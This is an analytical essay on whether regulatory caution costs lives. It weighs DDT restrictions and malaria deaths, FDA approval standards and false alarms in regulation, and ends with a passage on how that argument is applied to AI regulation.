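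The American order of 1972 cannot have caused an epidemic that peaked in 1969. Nor did it stop Sri Lanka from returning to DDT, which the government had already done during the epidemic. DDT failed there because mosquitoes became resistant to it. The government's Anti-Malaria Campaign first detected resistance in 1969 and had found it in every malaria-carrying species by 1974. *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* reports that both farmers and health workers had used DDT heavily, so farming may have been only partly to blame for the resistance.

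Sri Lanka does show that ending a spraying programme too early can be disastrous. If the government had continued to spray in 1963 and kept looking for cases, it might have avoided most of the epidemic. But the number of cases is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because about 99.9 percent of the infections were *Plasmodium vivax*, a form of malaria that kills far less often than *Plasmodium falciparum*, the main form in Africa. Sri Lanka finally eliminated malaria without DDT, and WHO certified it as free of the disease in 2016.

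### India and the 500 million lives

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a similar argument about India. According to the article, DDT cut malaria there from 100 million cases in 1953 to 150,000 in 1966, and deaths from nearly a million a year in the 1940s to about 1,500. In this account, the disease returned because of the American ban and because aid agencies turned against DDT. But Palmer points out that India never stopped using DDT. Reported cases climbed to more than 6 million in 1976 while health workers were still spraying it, and resistance to DDT has since spread across almost the whole country.

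The Cato article also repeats the most famous figure in the debate, that DDT had saved 500 million lives from malaria by 1970, and correctly credits it to the US National Academy of Sciences. *The Life Sciences*, a survey of biology that the academy published in 1970, states that DDT had prevented 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades. It gives no calculation or source for the figure.

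The figure is impossible. DDT would have had to prevent 20 million deaths a year for 25 years, about twenty times India's annual malaria toll before DDT, but malaria experts of the 1940s and 1950s put deaths worldwide at between 2 million and 3.5 million a year. Even if DDT had prevented all of those deaths from 1945 to 1970, it would have saved 50 million to 88 million people. The true number must be lower, because most of Africa never had a large spraying programme. Whoever produced the figure may have confused deaths with illnesses.

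DDT still saved an enormous number of people. If the Cato article's figures for India are roughly right, malaria control there alone may have prevented more than 10 million deaths by 1970, although drugs were responsible for part of this. That is a good reason to take seriously any decision that kept DDT from people who needed it.

### South Africa gives up DDT and takes it back

South Africa provides the best evidence that moving away from DDT led to deaths. It had sprayed DDT in houses since 1946 and had wiped out *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that bites people indoors and spreads malaria very efficiently. In 1996 two of the three provinces with malaria, KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga, switched to deltamethrin, one of a newer class of insecticides called pyrethroids.

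Officials made the switch partly out of environmental concern and partly because householders disliked the visible residue DDT left on their walls. *Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa* also mentions complaints about bedbugs. Tests had suggested that deltamethrin would work as well as DDT for about the same cost, so officials did not think they were accepting more malaria in return for a cleaner environment.

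Cases rose sevenfold between 1995 and 2000. *SA spends R68m a year fighting malaria* (Streek, 2000) reports the national figures for 1998 and 1999, which the health minister gave to Parliament. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012) provides the figures from 2000 onwards.

| Year | Cases in South Africa | Cases in KwaZulu-Natal |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 8,750 | – |
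| 1998 | 26,445 | about 14,000 |
| 1999 | 51,535 | about 28,000 |
| 2000 | 63,663 | 41,786 |
| 2001 | 25,731 | 9,473 |
| 2010 | 6,741 | 380 |

The first part of the surge probably had little to do with DDT. *Malaria* (1996), a bulletin published that March by South Africa's Department of Health, attributed a sharp rise in cases to three months of heavy rain. Northern Province also reported high numbers, though it was not one of the two provinces that had just changed insecticide. By April the department had counted more than 16,000 cases and at least 108 deaths.

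In 1999 researchers found that the mosquito *Anopheles funestus* had returned to KwaZulu-Natal and was surviving in houses sprayed with deltamethrin, a pyrethroid. The mosquitoes were resistant to pyrethroids, but DDT killed every one the researchers tested. The province began using DDT again in early 2000, and malaria cases there fell by 77 percent the next year, compared with 26 percent in the rest of South Africa.

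DDT was not the only cause of that fall. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) reports that by 2000 the standard malaria drug cured only 11 percent of patients. KwaZulu-Natal introduced a much better drug in January 2001. House spraying also began across the border in southern Mozambique in October 2000, which probably reduced the number of infected people and mosquitoes entering the province. But cases in KwaZulu-Natal fell in December 2000, before the new drug arrived and in a month when they normally rise, so DDT probably had a large effect of its own.

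Based on official figures, South Africa had about 115,000 more malaria cases from 1998 to 2000 than it would have had at the 1995 rate. In 2000, 0.7 percent of reported cases were fatal (453 of 63,663). At that rate, the extra cases led to roughly 800 deaths. The failing drug, the weather and the change of insecticide all contributed to the increase. If the change of insecticide accounted for half of it, giving up DDT caused roughly 400 deaths in those three years.

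Environmental caution was partly responsible for this harm. But South Africa could reverse its decision as soon as it found the cause, because no law prevented it. The Mail & Guardian's *DDT used to counter malaria in KZN* (2000) reported that the province had brought DDT back "despite a worldwide ban", but no such ban existed, and countries didn't adopt the Stockholm Convention until more than a year later.

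South Africa might have avoided much of the harm by testing its mosquitoes for resistance more often. Mozambique had replaced DDT in 1993 with a different pyrethroid from the one South Africa used, and *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* (Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues, 2007) reports that resistance soon appeared there. Mozambique brought DDT back in 2005.

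### Spraying and malaria in Latin America

Donald Roberts, a malaria researcher at the American military's medical university, published the best-known statistical case for DDT with three colleagues in 1997. They compared houses sprayed per person with confirmed malaria cases per person in South American countries from 1959 onwards. Malaria was low when governments sprayed many houses, and it rose as they sprayed fewer. Ecuador increased its use of DDT after 1993 and was the only country to report a large fall in malaria, of 61 percent, in the following years.

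At least part of this correlation is probably causal, since it would be surprising if cutting back on spraying had done no harm. But other things changed at the same time. Settlers and gold miners moved into the Amazon, where they lived in flimsy shelters with few walls to spray. Parasites became resistant to the usual drugs. A debt crisis in the 1980s forced governments to cut health services in general. The correlation is also evidence about the effect of spraying less, not the effect of replacing DDT with another insecticide.

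Roberts and his colleagues blamed much of the decline in spraying on WHO, which had shifted its strategy from killing mosquitoes to finding and treating patients. If they were right, this was a harmful mistake in health policy, but not mainly a restriction on a chemical. Also, few of the region's malaria cases were fatal. Most were *Plasmodium vivax*, and around 2000 governments there reported hundreds of malaria deaths a year, out of about a million cases.

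### Did donors keep DDT from poor countries?

Many governments could not afford to spray without aid, so donors could block DDT even where no law banned it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that the US State Department gave aid only if countries did not use pesticides banned in America, and that other Western governments set similar terms. In 2000 the *British Medical Journal* reported that Mozambique had stopped using DDT because donors, who paid for about 80 percent of its health budget, would not allow it.

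Allan Schapira, who worked on malaria at WHO, confirmed part of the charge. He said donors had sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where a government wanted DDT and "there was evidence that it was the best option". John Quiggin, an Australian economist, and Tim Lambert, a computer scientist, quoted him in a 2008 Prospect article defending Carson. Since the quotation counts against their own side, it is good evidence that donor pressure was real.

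Amir Attaran, a lawyer and biologist, was among the most effective critics of this pressure. In 2000, while countries were negotiating the Stockholm Convention, he and the South African malaria researcher Rajendra Maharaj attacked what they called a global campaign to ban DDT. The World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) wanted a 2007 deadline for ending all use of DDT. Hundreds of doctors and scientists signed a letter of protest. WWF dropped the deadline, and the treaty allowed DDT for disease control. A ban in 2007 would have taken away the insecticide that had just helped to end South Africa's epidemic, so the critics were right about the danger of a ban, and they helped to prevent one.

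According to The Nation, Attaran said of environmental groups' early support for a ban, "You can only accuse them of naïveté." Some of the pressure against DDT was commercial. The same article quotes a leaked email in which a manager at Bayer, which makes more expensive insecticides, called DDT "a commercial threat" and supported a European ban on farm imports from countries that used it. A country that exports food might well avoid DDT if it feared such a ban.

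Quiggin and Lambert also argued that the story of a deadly ban had spread because of a publicity campaign by groups with links to the tobacco industry, which wanted to discredit environmental regulation in general. They named Roger Bate, an economist who founded the pressure group Africa Fighting Malaria, and he replied in the same magazine. Tobacco money may help to explain why the story became popular, but it is not evidence about whether DDT saved lives or whether donors discouraged its use.

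Bate has a better argument in *The Excellent Powder* (2010), which he wrote with Roberts and Richard Tren. They argued that besides poisoning mosquitoes, DDT keeps many of them from entering a house and drives others out before they bite, sometimes even when they are resistant to the poison. If so, resistance is a weaker objection than Quiggin and Lambert suggest. But repelling mosquitoes protects the people in a sprayed house more than their neighbours, because a mosquito that survives can bite someone else. The Nation reports that by 1957 mosquitoes in Venezuela were avoiding sprayed walls and biting people outdoors. DDT also lost much of its effect in Sri Lanka and India once resistance had spread.

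There is no reliable count of deaths from donor pressure, but a rough calculation shows what share of malaria deaths a large toll would require. If malaria killed an average of 800,000 people a year from 1972 to 2006, when WHO publicly endorsed DDT for indoor spraying, it killed about 27 million in total. Milloy's clock counts all of them as deaths from the ban. Donor pressure would have to have caused one in 27 of these deaths to reach even one million, and about one in 90 to reach the Competitive Enterprise Institute's "several hundred thousand", if that means 300,000.

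Neither share is impossible, but most of the deaths were in Africa, and Palmer writes that no one had ever attempted malaria control there on a continental scale. Projects were local, and many ended after a few years. To spray a country's houses, a government needs both insecticide and trained teams who can reach every village once or twice a year. Before 2000, donors paid for little malaria control of any kind in Africa. If donors had been willing to buy DDT but nothing else, most of the people who died would probably have died anyway.

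Researchers can plausibly link hundreds of deaths, such as those in South Africa, to a move away from DDT. The full toll may be many times higher, because donors influenced countries that had much more malaria and kept much worse records. But nobody has shown that it reached the hundreds of thousands, let alone millions. The claim fails mainly on causation when judged by the tests applied to the other cases. DDT was ready to use and it worked, but regulation was seldom the reason people went without it.

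### Does DDT harm people?

Carson feared that DDT caused cancer. In 1972, after seven months of hearings, the examiner, Edmund Sweeney, advised the EPA that DDT was "not a carcinogenic hazard to man", and the agency's head overruled him. Critics still quote Sweeney's finding, but the evidence has changed. In 2015 WHO's cancer agency classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans. The same year, researchers who had followed California families for half a century reported on the daughters of women who were pregnant in the 1960s. Those whose mothers had the most of one form of DDT in their blood were nearly four times as likely to develop breast cancer by age 52 as those whose mothers had the least. The study included only about 100 women with cancer, so the true ratio could be considerably lower.

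DDT's possible effects on babies matter more for a count of deaths. Some studies have linked DDT to premature birth and shorter breastfeeding, both of which can kill infants in poor countries. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Aimin Chen warned in *The Lancet* in 2005 that these effects might kill as many infants as spraying saves. If so, spraying would reduce infant deaths overall only where malaria was killing a great many infants. But the links come from observational studies, and other differences between the mothers could explain part of them.

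Palmer considers the risk to people in sprayed houses trivial compared with malaria, and thinks there is substantial evidence of harm only for workers who handled DDT for years. That is too dismissive of the studies on pregnancy and breast cancer, but the conclusion is still right for a place in the middle of an epidemic with no other effective insecticide, such as KwaZulu-Natal in 2000. Where malaria is rare, or another method works just as well, even a small risk to infants is a good reason to choose something else.

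The harm to wildlife was the strongest reason for the American ban. DDT thinned the eggshells of eagles, falcons and pelicans so much that the eggs broke in the nest. The Competitive Enterprise Institute disputes the harm by citing an experiment in which 80 percent of eggs from quail fed DDT hatched, compared with 83.9 percent for other quail, but quail are much less sensitive to DDT than those birds. Indoor spraying puts far less DDT into the environment than farming did, so this evidence supports a ban on using DDT on farms but not on using it to control malaria.

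### Substitutes, resistance and the treaty since 2025

Health programmes now have better alternatives to DDT than they did in 1972. Quiggin and Lambert note that in 2007 WHO judged bed nets treated with a long-lasting insecticide to be better value than spraying houses with DDT in places with high transmission. A 2015 study in *Nature* estimated that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000. It attributed 68 percent of these to nets, 22 percent to new drugs and 10 percent to indoor spraying with any insecticide. A country that gives up DDT today therefore loses much less than it would have in the 1950s.

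Most of the bed nets used in place of DDT rely on pyrethroids. These attack the same part of a mosquito's nerves as DDT does, so some mutations protect mosquitoes against both. Resistance to pyrethroids is now widespread in Africa. Manufacturers have responded with nets that combine two chemicals, and programmes can spray other types of insecticide, though these often cost more.

DDT remains legal for malaria control, but few countries still use it. India, for years the only known producer, had aimed to phase it out by the end of 2024. Some governments have pushed for a phase-out deadline for all countries. At a treaty conference in 2011, Africa Fighting Malaria accused the European Union of pressing other delegations to accept one, and reported that India and the African countries had refused.

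In 2022 the treaty's members opened talks with the countries registered to use DDT on a possible plan to phase it out. In May 2025 they decided to continue the talks, and a fourth round took place in Geneva in May 2026 (the Stockholm Convention's *4th meeting of the Intersessional Process of consultations on DDT (IP4)*). The treaty's expert group, which reviews every two years whether anyone still needs DDT, met there in September (the Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*). A phase-out would do little harm in a country where nets and other insecticides work. But if a substitute failed after the last factory had closed, a health ministry in the position of KwaZulu-Natal's in 2000 would have no DDT to go back to.

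## How much caution is the right amount for a regulator?

In a 1974 speech to the National Press Club, the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. Hearings to criticise its approvals, he said, had been too frequent to count. "The message to FDA staff could not be clearer," he added. Critics have quoted him ever since as evidence that officials fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, and are therefore too cautious.

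### Who punishes the regulator?

The public blames officials for the victims of a bad drug but seldom hears of the victims of delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller says his supervisor found the evidence compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. His account is good evidence that officials fear blame, but that fear did little harm in this case, since the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the company applied.

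Schmidt also had his own reasons to complain about Congress. According to Citeline's *FORMER FDA COMMISSIONER ALEXANDER "MAC" SCHMIDT (1930-1991)*, he ran the agency while Senator Edward Kennedy was investigating claims that its reviewers favoured the drug industry. His remark describes which decisions Congress investigated, but not how much the investigations changed reviewers' decisions.

Companies, patients and politicians also press the FDA to approve drugs. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at its headquarters to demand faster access to treatment. A Cato Institute essay argues that consumers have much more influence over the agency than they did half a century ago, and that companies remain influential. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. The incentive to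 delay is therefore probably strongest for diseases whose patients are unorganised.

Pressure can also lead a regulator to approve a drug on weak evidence. Patient groups campaigned for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, and the FDA approved it in 2021, although none of the agency's 11 outside advisers had endorsed the main trial as proof that it worked. Two congressional committees then investigated the approval, as Schmidt would have predicted, but the prospect of an investigation had not stopped the FDA.

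Regulators of chemicals may even have the opposite bias. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner argue that agencies tend to avoid acting on hazards. An agency that admits a hazard must then do something about it, and the industry may sue or accuse it of causing hysteria.

These two accounts are compatible, because in both the safest course for an official is to do nothing. Doing nothing keeps a product that needs premarket approval off the market, and leaves a product that is already on sale there. The incentive argument therefore predicts too much delay for new drugs and too little restriction of old ones, and Britain's slow response to practolol fits the second prediction. Measuring either bias requires an estimate of the right amount of caution, which the incentive argument doesn't provide.

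### Calculating a standard of proof

A useless drug sometimes looks effective in a trial by chance. Regulators usually set the pass mark so that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent probability of passing, a probability statisticians call the false-positive rate. A stricter pass mark rejects more drugs that work unless the trial is larger, and a larger trial makes patients wait longer for the drug.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the false-positive rate that does the least harm to patients. The full calculation appears in an earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. It assumes that half of all drugs reaching a large trial work, and that the other half do nothing except cause side effects. It measures harm per patient on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to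 1, for death. The side effects of a useless drug score 0.07, a figure taken from American data on the harm done by medical treatment. Rejecting a good drug costs each patient the full severity of the disease:

*severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)*

Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71. Prostate cancer scores only 0.05, because most men who have it live for years. For a disease with *N* patients, the total to minimise is:

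*expected harm = ½ × N × 0.07 × chance of approving a useless drug + ½ × N × severity × chance of rejecting a good drug + harm from the trial*

The last term covers volunteers who take a useless drug and patients who wait while the trial runs. For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is:

*pass mark = d ÷ 2 − ln(severity ÷ 0.07) ÷ d*

Here *d* is the average test score of a drug that works, on a scale where useless drugs average zero. If the disease is as bad as the side effects, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark is halfway between zero and *d*. A more severe disease lowers the pass mark. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.8 and the pass mark about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96.

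Stated as a probability, the rule is that the regulator should approve the drug after the trial if the chance that it works is greater than 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + severity). This threshold is 9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 58 percent for prostate cancer. It is higher for prostate cancer because a man with a mild case has more to lose from the side effects of a useless drug than a dying patient does.

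The next table applies the usual rate and the paper's preferred rate to 1,000 pancreatic cancer drugs, 500 of which work, in trials of the same size. The harm score multiplies the number of each kind of mistake by its harm per patient.

| | 2.5 percent rate | 27.9 percent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 13 | 139 |
| Good drugs rejected | 96 | 6 |
| Harm score | 69 | 14 |

The looser standard approves 126 more useless drugs and 90 more good ones. Since missing a good drug is ten times as harmful as approving a useless one, total harm falls by about four fifths.

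Montazerhodjat and Lo repeated the calculation for 25 leading causes of death and found the usual 2.5 percent false-positive rate too strict for 20 of them. Besides pancreatic cancer, these included cirrhosis (with a best rate of 16.6 percent), liver cancer (15.8), lung cancer (14.6) and Alzheimer's disease (5.1). The usual rate was too lax for the other five: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (with a best rate of 1.5 percent), breast cancer (1.4), diabetes (1.3), prostate cancer (1.2) and chronic kidney disease (1.1). The 2019 version of the paper gives best rates of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

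In the FEE article that used the phrase "invisible graveyard", Alex Tabarrok praised the working paper under a line calling the FDA "far too conservative". The paper supports that description for the deadliest diseases. But the five diseases that warrant a stricter standard are common, accounting for about three quarters of all the cases in the sample.

### How firm is the 27.9 percent?

The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the paper's assumptions, including that half the drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that the best false-positive rate would rise to 51.2 percent if 60 percent of the drugs worked. They do not report what happens if fewer than half work, although most drugs that once looked promising against this cancer have failed. The paper also uses the same side-effect score for every drug, although many cancer drugs are highly toxic.

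The third assumption matters most. The model counts the full severity of the disease as the loss from each good drug rejected, as if every good drug were a cure. But the trials in the model are designed to detect a small benefit, and many real cancer drugs add only a few months of life. The table shows the results of rerunning the paper's formulas with other assumptions.

| Assumption about pancreatic cancer drugs | Best false-positive rate |
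|---|---|
| Half work, and a good drug removes all the harm of the disease (the paper's assumption) | 27.9 percent |
| One in five works | about 7 percent |
| Half work, but side effects are four times as bad | about 7 percent |
| Half work, but a good drug removes only a tenth of the harm | about 4 percent |
| One in five works, and a good drug removes only a tenth of the harm | about 2 percent |

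Under the assumptions in the last row, the usual standard is slightly too lax even for pancreatic cancer. The paper makes a good case that the standard of proof should vary with the disease, but its figure of 27.9 percent is much less secure.

A standard loose enough to approve 27.9 percent of useless drugs would also give companies good reason to put weaker drugs into trials. If the share of drugs that work fell to one in ten and the regulator kept that standard, about 72 percent of the drugs it approved would be useless.

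But the FDA's actual standard has often been stricter than 2.5 percent. It has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts. For cancer drugs, it often accepts one trial. It can also relax its demands when patients have few other treatments, and the UCLA Anderson Review describes a model meant to help it do this consistently. The model takes into account that patients who have tried everything else may accept a drug that newly diagnosed patients would think too risky.

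### How many alarms were false?

Another way to judge whether regulators are too cautious is to count how many of their past warnings were mistaken. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, did this for alleged cases of over-regulation, and the European Environment Agency chapter presents the results in detail. The researchers searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases, most of them from a few books and websites critical of regulation.

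A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
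| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four was a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. Another was the FDA's reluctance to allow irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. The other two did not restrict a product. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it feared the return of a crop disease, and in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

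Some 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. Hansen and Tickner classify the programme as excessive caution about a disease. Henry Miller classifies it as a wrongful approval, because the FDA let through a vaccine with an unknown side effect. Both descriptions are accurate, because officials rushed the vaccine as a precaution against the flu.

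The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but rejected the researchers' method. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argued that they had used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that their categories involve judgement and that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Their definition also makes a false alarm very hard to prove. They note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic, so a mistaken cancer warning could easily remain unsettled for decades. They count genetically modified organisms among the unsettled cases.

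A bigger problem is that the definition depends on whether a hazard existed, while critics usually ask whether restricting it did more harm than good. The review lists DDT and malaria as a real risk, but someone can accept that DDT is harmful and still think malaria is worse. The National Academies make the related point that caution protects people only if removing one hazard does not create significant new ones. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further and calls the strongest versions of the precautionary principle incoherent, because restrictions create risks too and a rule against all risk would forbid the restrictions themselves.

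The review is therefore good evidence that critics of regulation have often cited bad examples. It can't show how often regulators are wrong, because its 88 cases were drawn from complaints about regulation rather than sampled from all decisions. It also omits some strong candidates for false alarms, such as the FDA's halt to beta-blocker trials over a feared cancer risk. Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms cost mainly money, but they had no complete estimate of the benefits of food irradiation, which might have prevented some serious food poisoning.

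### Is delaying a drug a kind of killing?

A formula can give equal weight to a death from delay and a death from a bad drug, but some people think the two differ morally. Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved far more life-years than they took. In *The value of lives lost and extended*, Dahlmann pointed out that the people harmed by a hastily approved drug might otherwise have been in no danger, while those who benefited were already ill. He asked whether "a life-year taken" is worth the same as "a life-year added".

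Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. This distinction gives critics of regulatory delay some support, although it seems to favour caution, since a bad drug kills people while delay leaves them to die of a disease. The regulator does not do the killing. When it wrongly approves a drug, a company sells the drug, a doctor prescribes it, and the regulator fails to stop them. When it wrongly delays a drug, it uses the threat of punishment to stop a willing company from supplying a willing patient. This is more like holding back a swimmer who is trying to reach a drowning man than like refusing to save the man, and most people would judge holding back the swimmer more harshly. The support is only partial, because by approving a drug the regulator also tells patients that they can trust it.

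An American court considered this comparison in a case named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. She had tried to get cetuximab, an experimental drug that the FDA approved for that type of cancer in 2006. Her father founded a group that sued for access to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. The group relied partly on an old legal rule against interfering with a rescue. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled against it, partly because nobody had yet shown that such drugs were safe or would help. (Burroughs is also an exception to the claim that victims of delay have no names, though nobody knows whether the drug would have saved her.)

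I think the court's answer is good early in a drug's development. Most drugs that enter human trials are never shown to be safe and effective, so holding them back is reasonable, just as it would be reasonable to hold back swimmers if most of them would pull the drowning man under. The answer gets weaker as evidence for a drug builds up. By the last months of a review, a company may have strong trial results, and a regulator who still delays needs a better reason than general uncertainty. The patient's consent also matters, because it is harder to justify stopping an informed adult from taking a risk than stopping a company from hiding one.

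Delay and haste harm different people, but this matters less when those people could not have known in advance which would harm them. Someone with pancreatic cancer cannot tell whether the next drug will help or harm them, so they have good reason to choose the rule with the lowest expected harm, even though some patients will end up worse off under it. This reasoning fails when one group gets the benefit and another bears the risk, as when pregnant women took thalidomide and it injured their children. A regulator should demand stronger proof in such cases.

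Giving extra weight to harm from bad drugs changes some decisions much more than others. If that harm counts double, the regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug when it has more than a 16 percent chance of working, instead of 9 percent. For a prostate cancer drug, the threshold rises from 58 to 74 percent. So for a disease that usually kills, even someone who thinks causing harm is much worse than allowing it could accept weak evidence of benefit.

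Victims of bad drugs can be named, but that is a poor reason to give them extra weight. People will often spend far more to rescue one trapped miner than to prevent several deaths among people who can't be identified in advance. But when a regulator makes its decision, nobody can name the people whom a bad drug will kill or those who will die waiting for a good one. Names and photographs appear only later, and although they can affect the regulator's reputation, they don't change the choice it faced.

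### The evidence that approval creates

The calculations so far treat a trial mostly as a delay, but trials also produce knowledge that patients and doctors use for decades. Requiring approval before sale gives companies a strong reason to pay for trials. If a company could sell a drug without proving that it works, running a trial would put its sales at risk, because the trial might show that the drug is useless. If the trial succeeded, competitors with similar drugs would share the benefit without paying.

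Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016), in *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, argue that the FDA now demands too much of this evidence because it fears blame. They want the agency to approve a drug once its maker has shown that it is safe and has its intended effect on the disease. An asthma drug, for example, would need to widen the airways, but its maker would not have to prove that patients lived longer or better. Researchers could study that after approval, using records from many more patients than any trial could include. Gulfo and colleagues point out that trials of long-term outcomes are slow, expensive and often inconclusive.

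Heart drugs show how dangerous this approach can be. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many assumed that the drugs would save lives. A government-funded trial then randomly assigned 1,498 survivors to one of the drugs or a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. At those rates, giving the drugs to 100,000 such patients for ten months would cause nearly 5,000 extra deaths. Doctors had not noticed the danger in ordinary practice because heart attack survivors often die suddenly even without the drugs.

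The trial took place after approval, which is when Gulfo and colleagues think such questions should be studied. But it could detect the harm because it assigned patients at random, which a study of ordinary medical records cannot do, and because the government paid for it rather than the companies selling the drugs.

Early access can also make it harder to find out whether a treatment works. In 2020 American doctors gave more than 70,000 Covid-19 patients plasma from people who had recovered, mostly outside randomised trials. With no proper comparison group, researchers could not tell whether the plasma saved lives. A British trial randomly assigned about 11,500 hospital patients to plasma or ordinary care and found that plasma did not reduce deaths.

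Caution can also prevent research, as it did when Squibb wanted to run an aspirin trial. A regulator that wants good evidence has to allow trials as well as require them.

A regulator can accept weaker proof for deadly diseases and still require large trials. The best pancreatic cancer trial in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model has 1,027 patients in each group, about a tenth fewer than the 1,150 in a conventional trial designed to detect the same benefit 85 percent of the time. The trial would produce nearly as much evidence, but the regulator would approve the drug on a less certain result. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, about twice the conventional number.

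## Who applies the argument to AI, and what would AI rules delay?

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". As Fortune (2023) reported, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*.

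Most critics of the FDA blamed it for holding back drugs that already existed. Andreessen's charge also covers AI that nobody has built yet, so it is more like the claim about drugs that companies never developed, and just as hard to check. In another article, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and added that AI might also end lives.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a more personal case in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. His father had died of an illness that became much more curable a few years later, and Amodei said this had taught him the value of faster progress. But someone can believe that delay leads to deaths and still want some delay. Foster (2026), in *AI leaders call for a slowdown*, reports that in September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that AI was advancing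 at an unsafe pace.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) makes the boldest recent version of the argument in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy argues that a pause would scare off investors and that AI might never recover, and concludes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Three weeks earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) had argued that a society that stopped developing AI would probably start again, and that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. They disagree mainly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

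Other opponents of AI rules talk about China instead of deaths. In July 2026 a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race."

### An FDA for AI?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the history of drug regulation. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that the United States should regulate the large-scale release of AI much as the FDA regulates drugs. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, published *Safe before sale*, a detailed proposal on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build many different products. It used the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices as its model, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying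 FDA oversight Lessons*.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American group critical of the AI industry, was more doubtful. It found that the FDA's approach works best for specific uses of AI, because a regulator can then test whether the product is safe and does its job. It warned that the difficulties of applying this approach to foundation models might be impossible to overcome.

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, reached a similar conclusion. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a rule that requires a company to run a minimum set of experiments and makes its licence depend at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple copy of this system would fit the most advanced AI badly. The product is hard to define, since a company can keep changing a model after release and other companies can build on it, and the possible harms are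 hard to list in advance.

The benefits are just as hard to test. The FDA can ask whether a heart drug prevents deaths in heart patients, but the same AI model may help one person find a drug and another write malicious software. A licensing agency could avoid this problem by judging only whether a model was dangerous. It would then resemble the FDA before 1962, when companies had to show safety but not efficacy. Such an agency would cause less delay, but it would have no formal way to accept a risk in exchange for large enough benefits.

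### Building, releasing and using

The number of deaths an AI rule might cause depends on what it delays. A limit on training would delay more capable models and could hold back every later use of them, including uses nobody has thought of. Its harm could therefore be the largest and is the hardest to estimate. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026.

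A rule on release delays only public access to a new model. The company can still use the model for its own research, and may be able to share it with hospitals or laboratories before the public gets it. Everyone else keeps using the previous model. If a government takes 30 days to review each new model, users are always about 30 days behind, but the delays don't add up unless the company has to release one model publicly before it can build the next.

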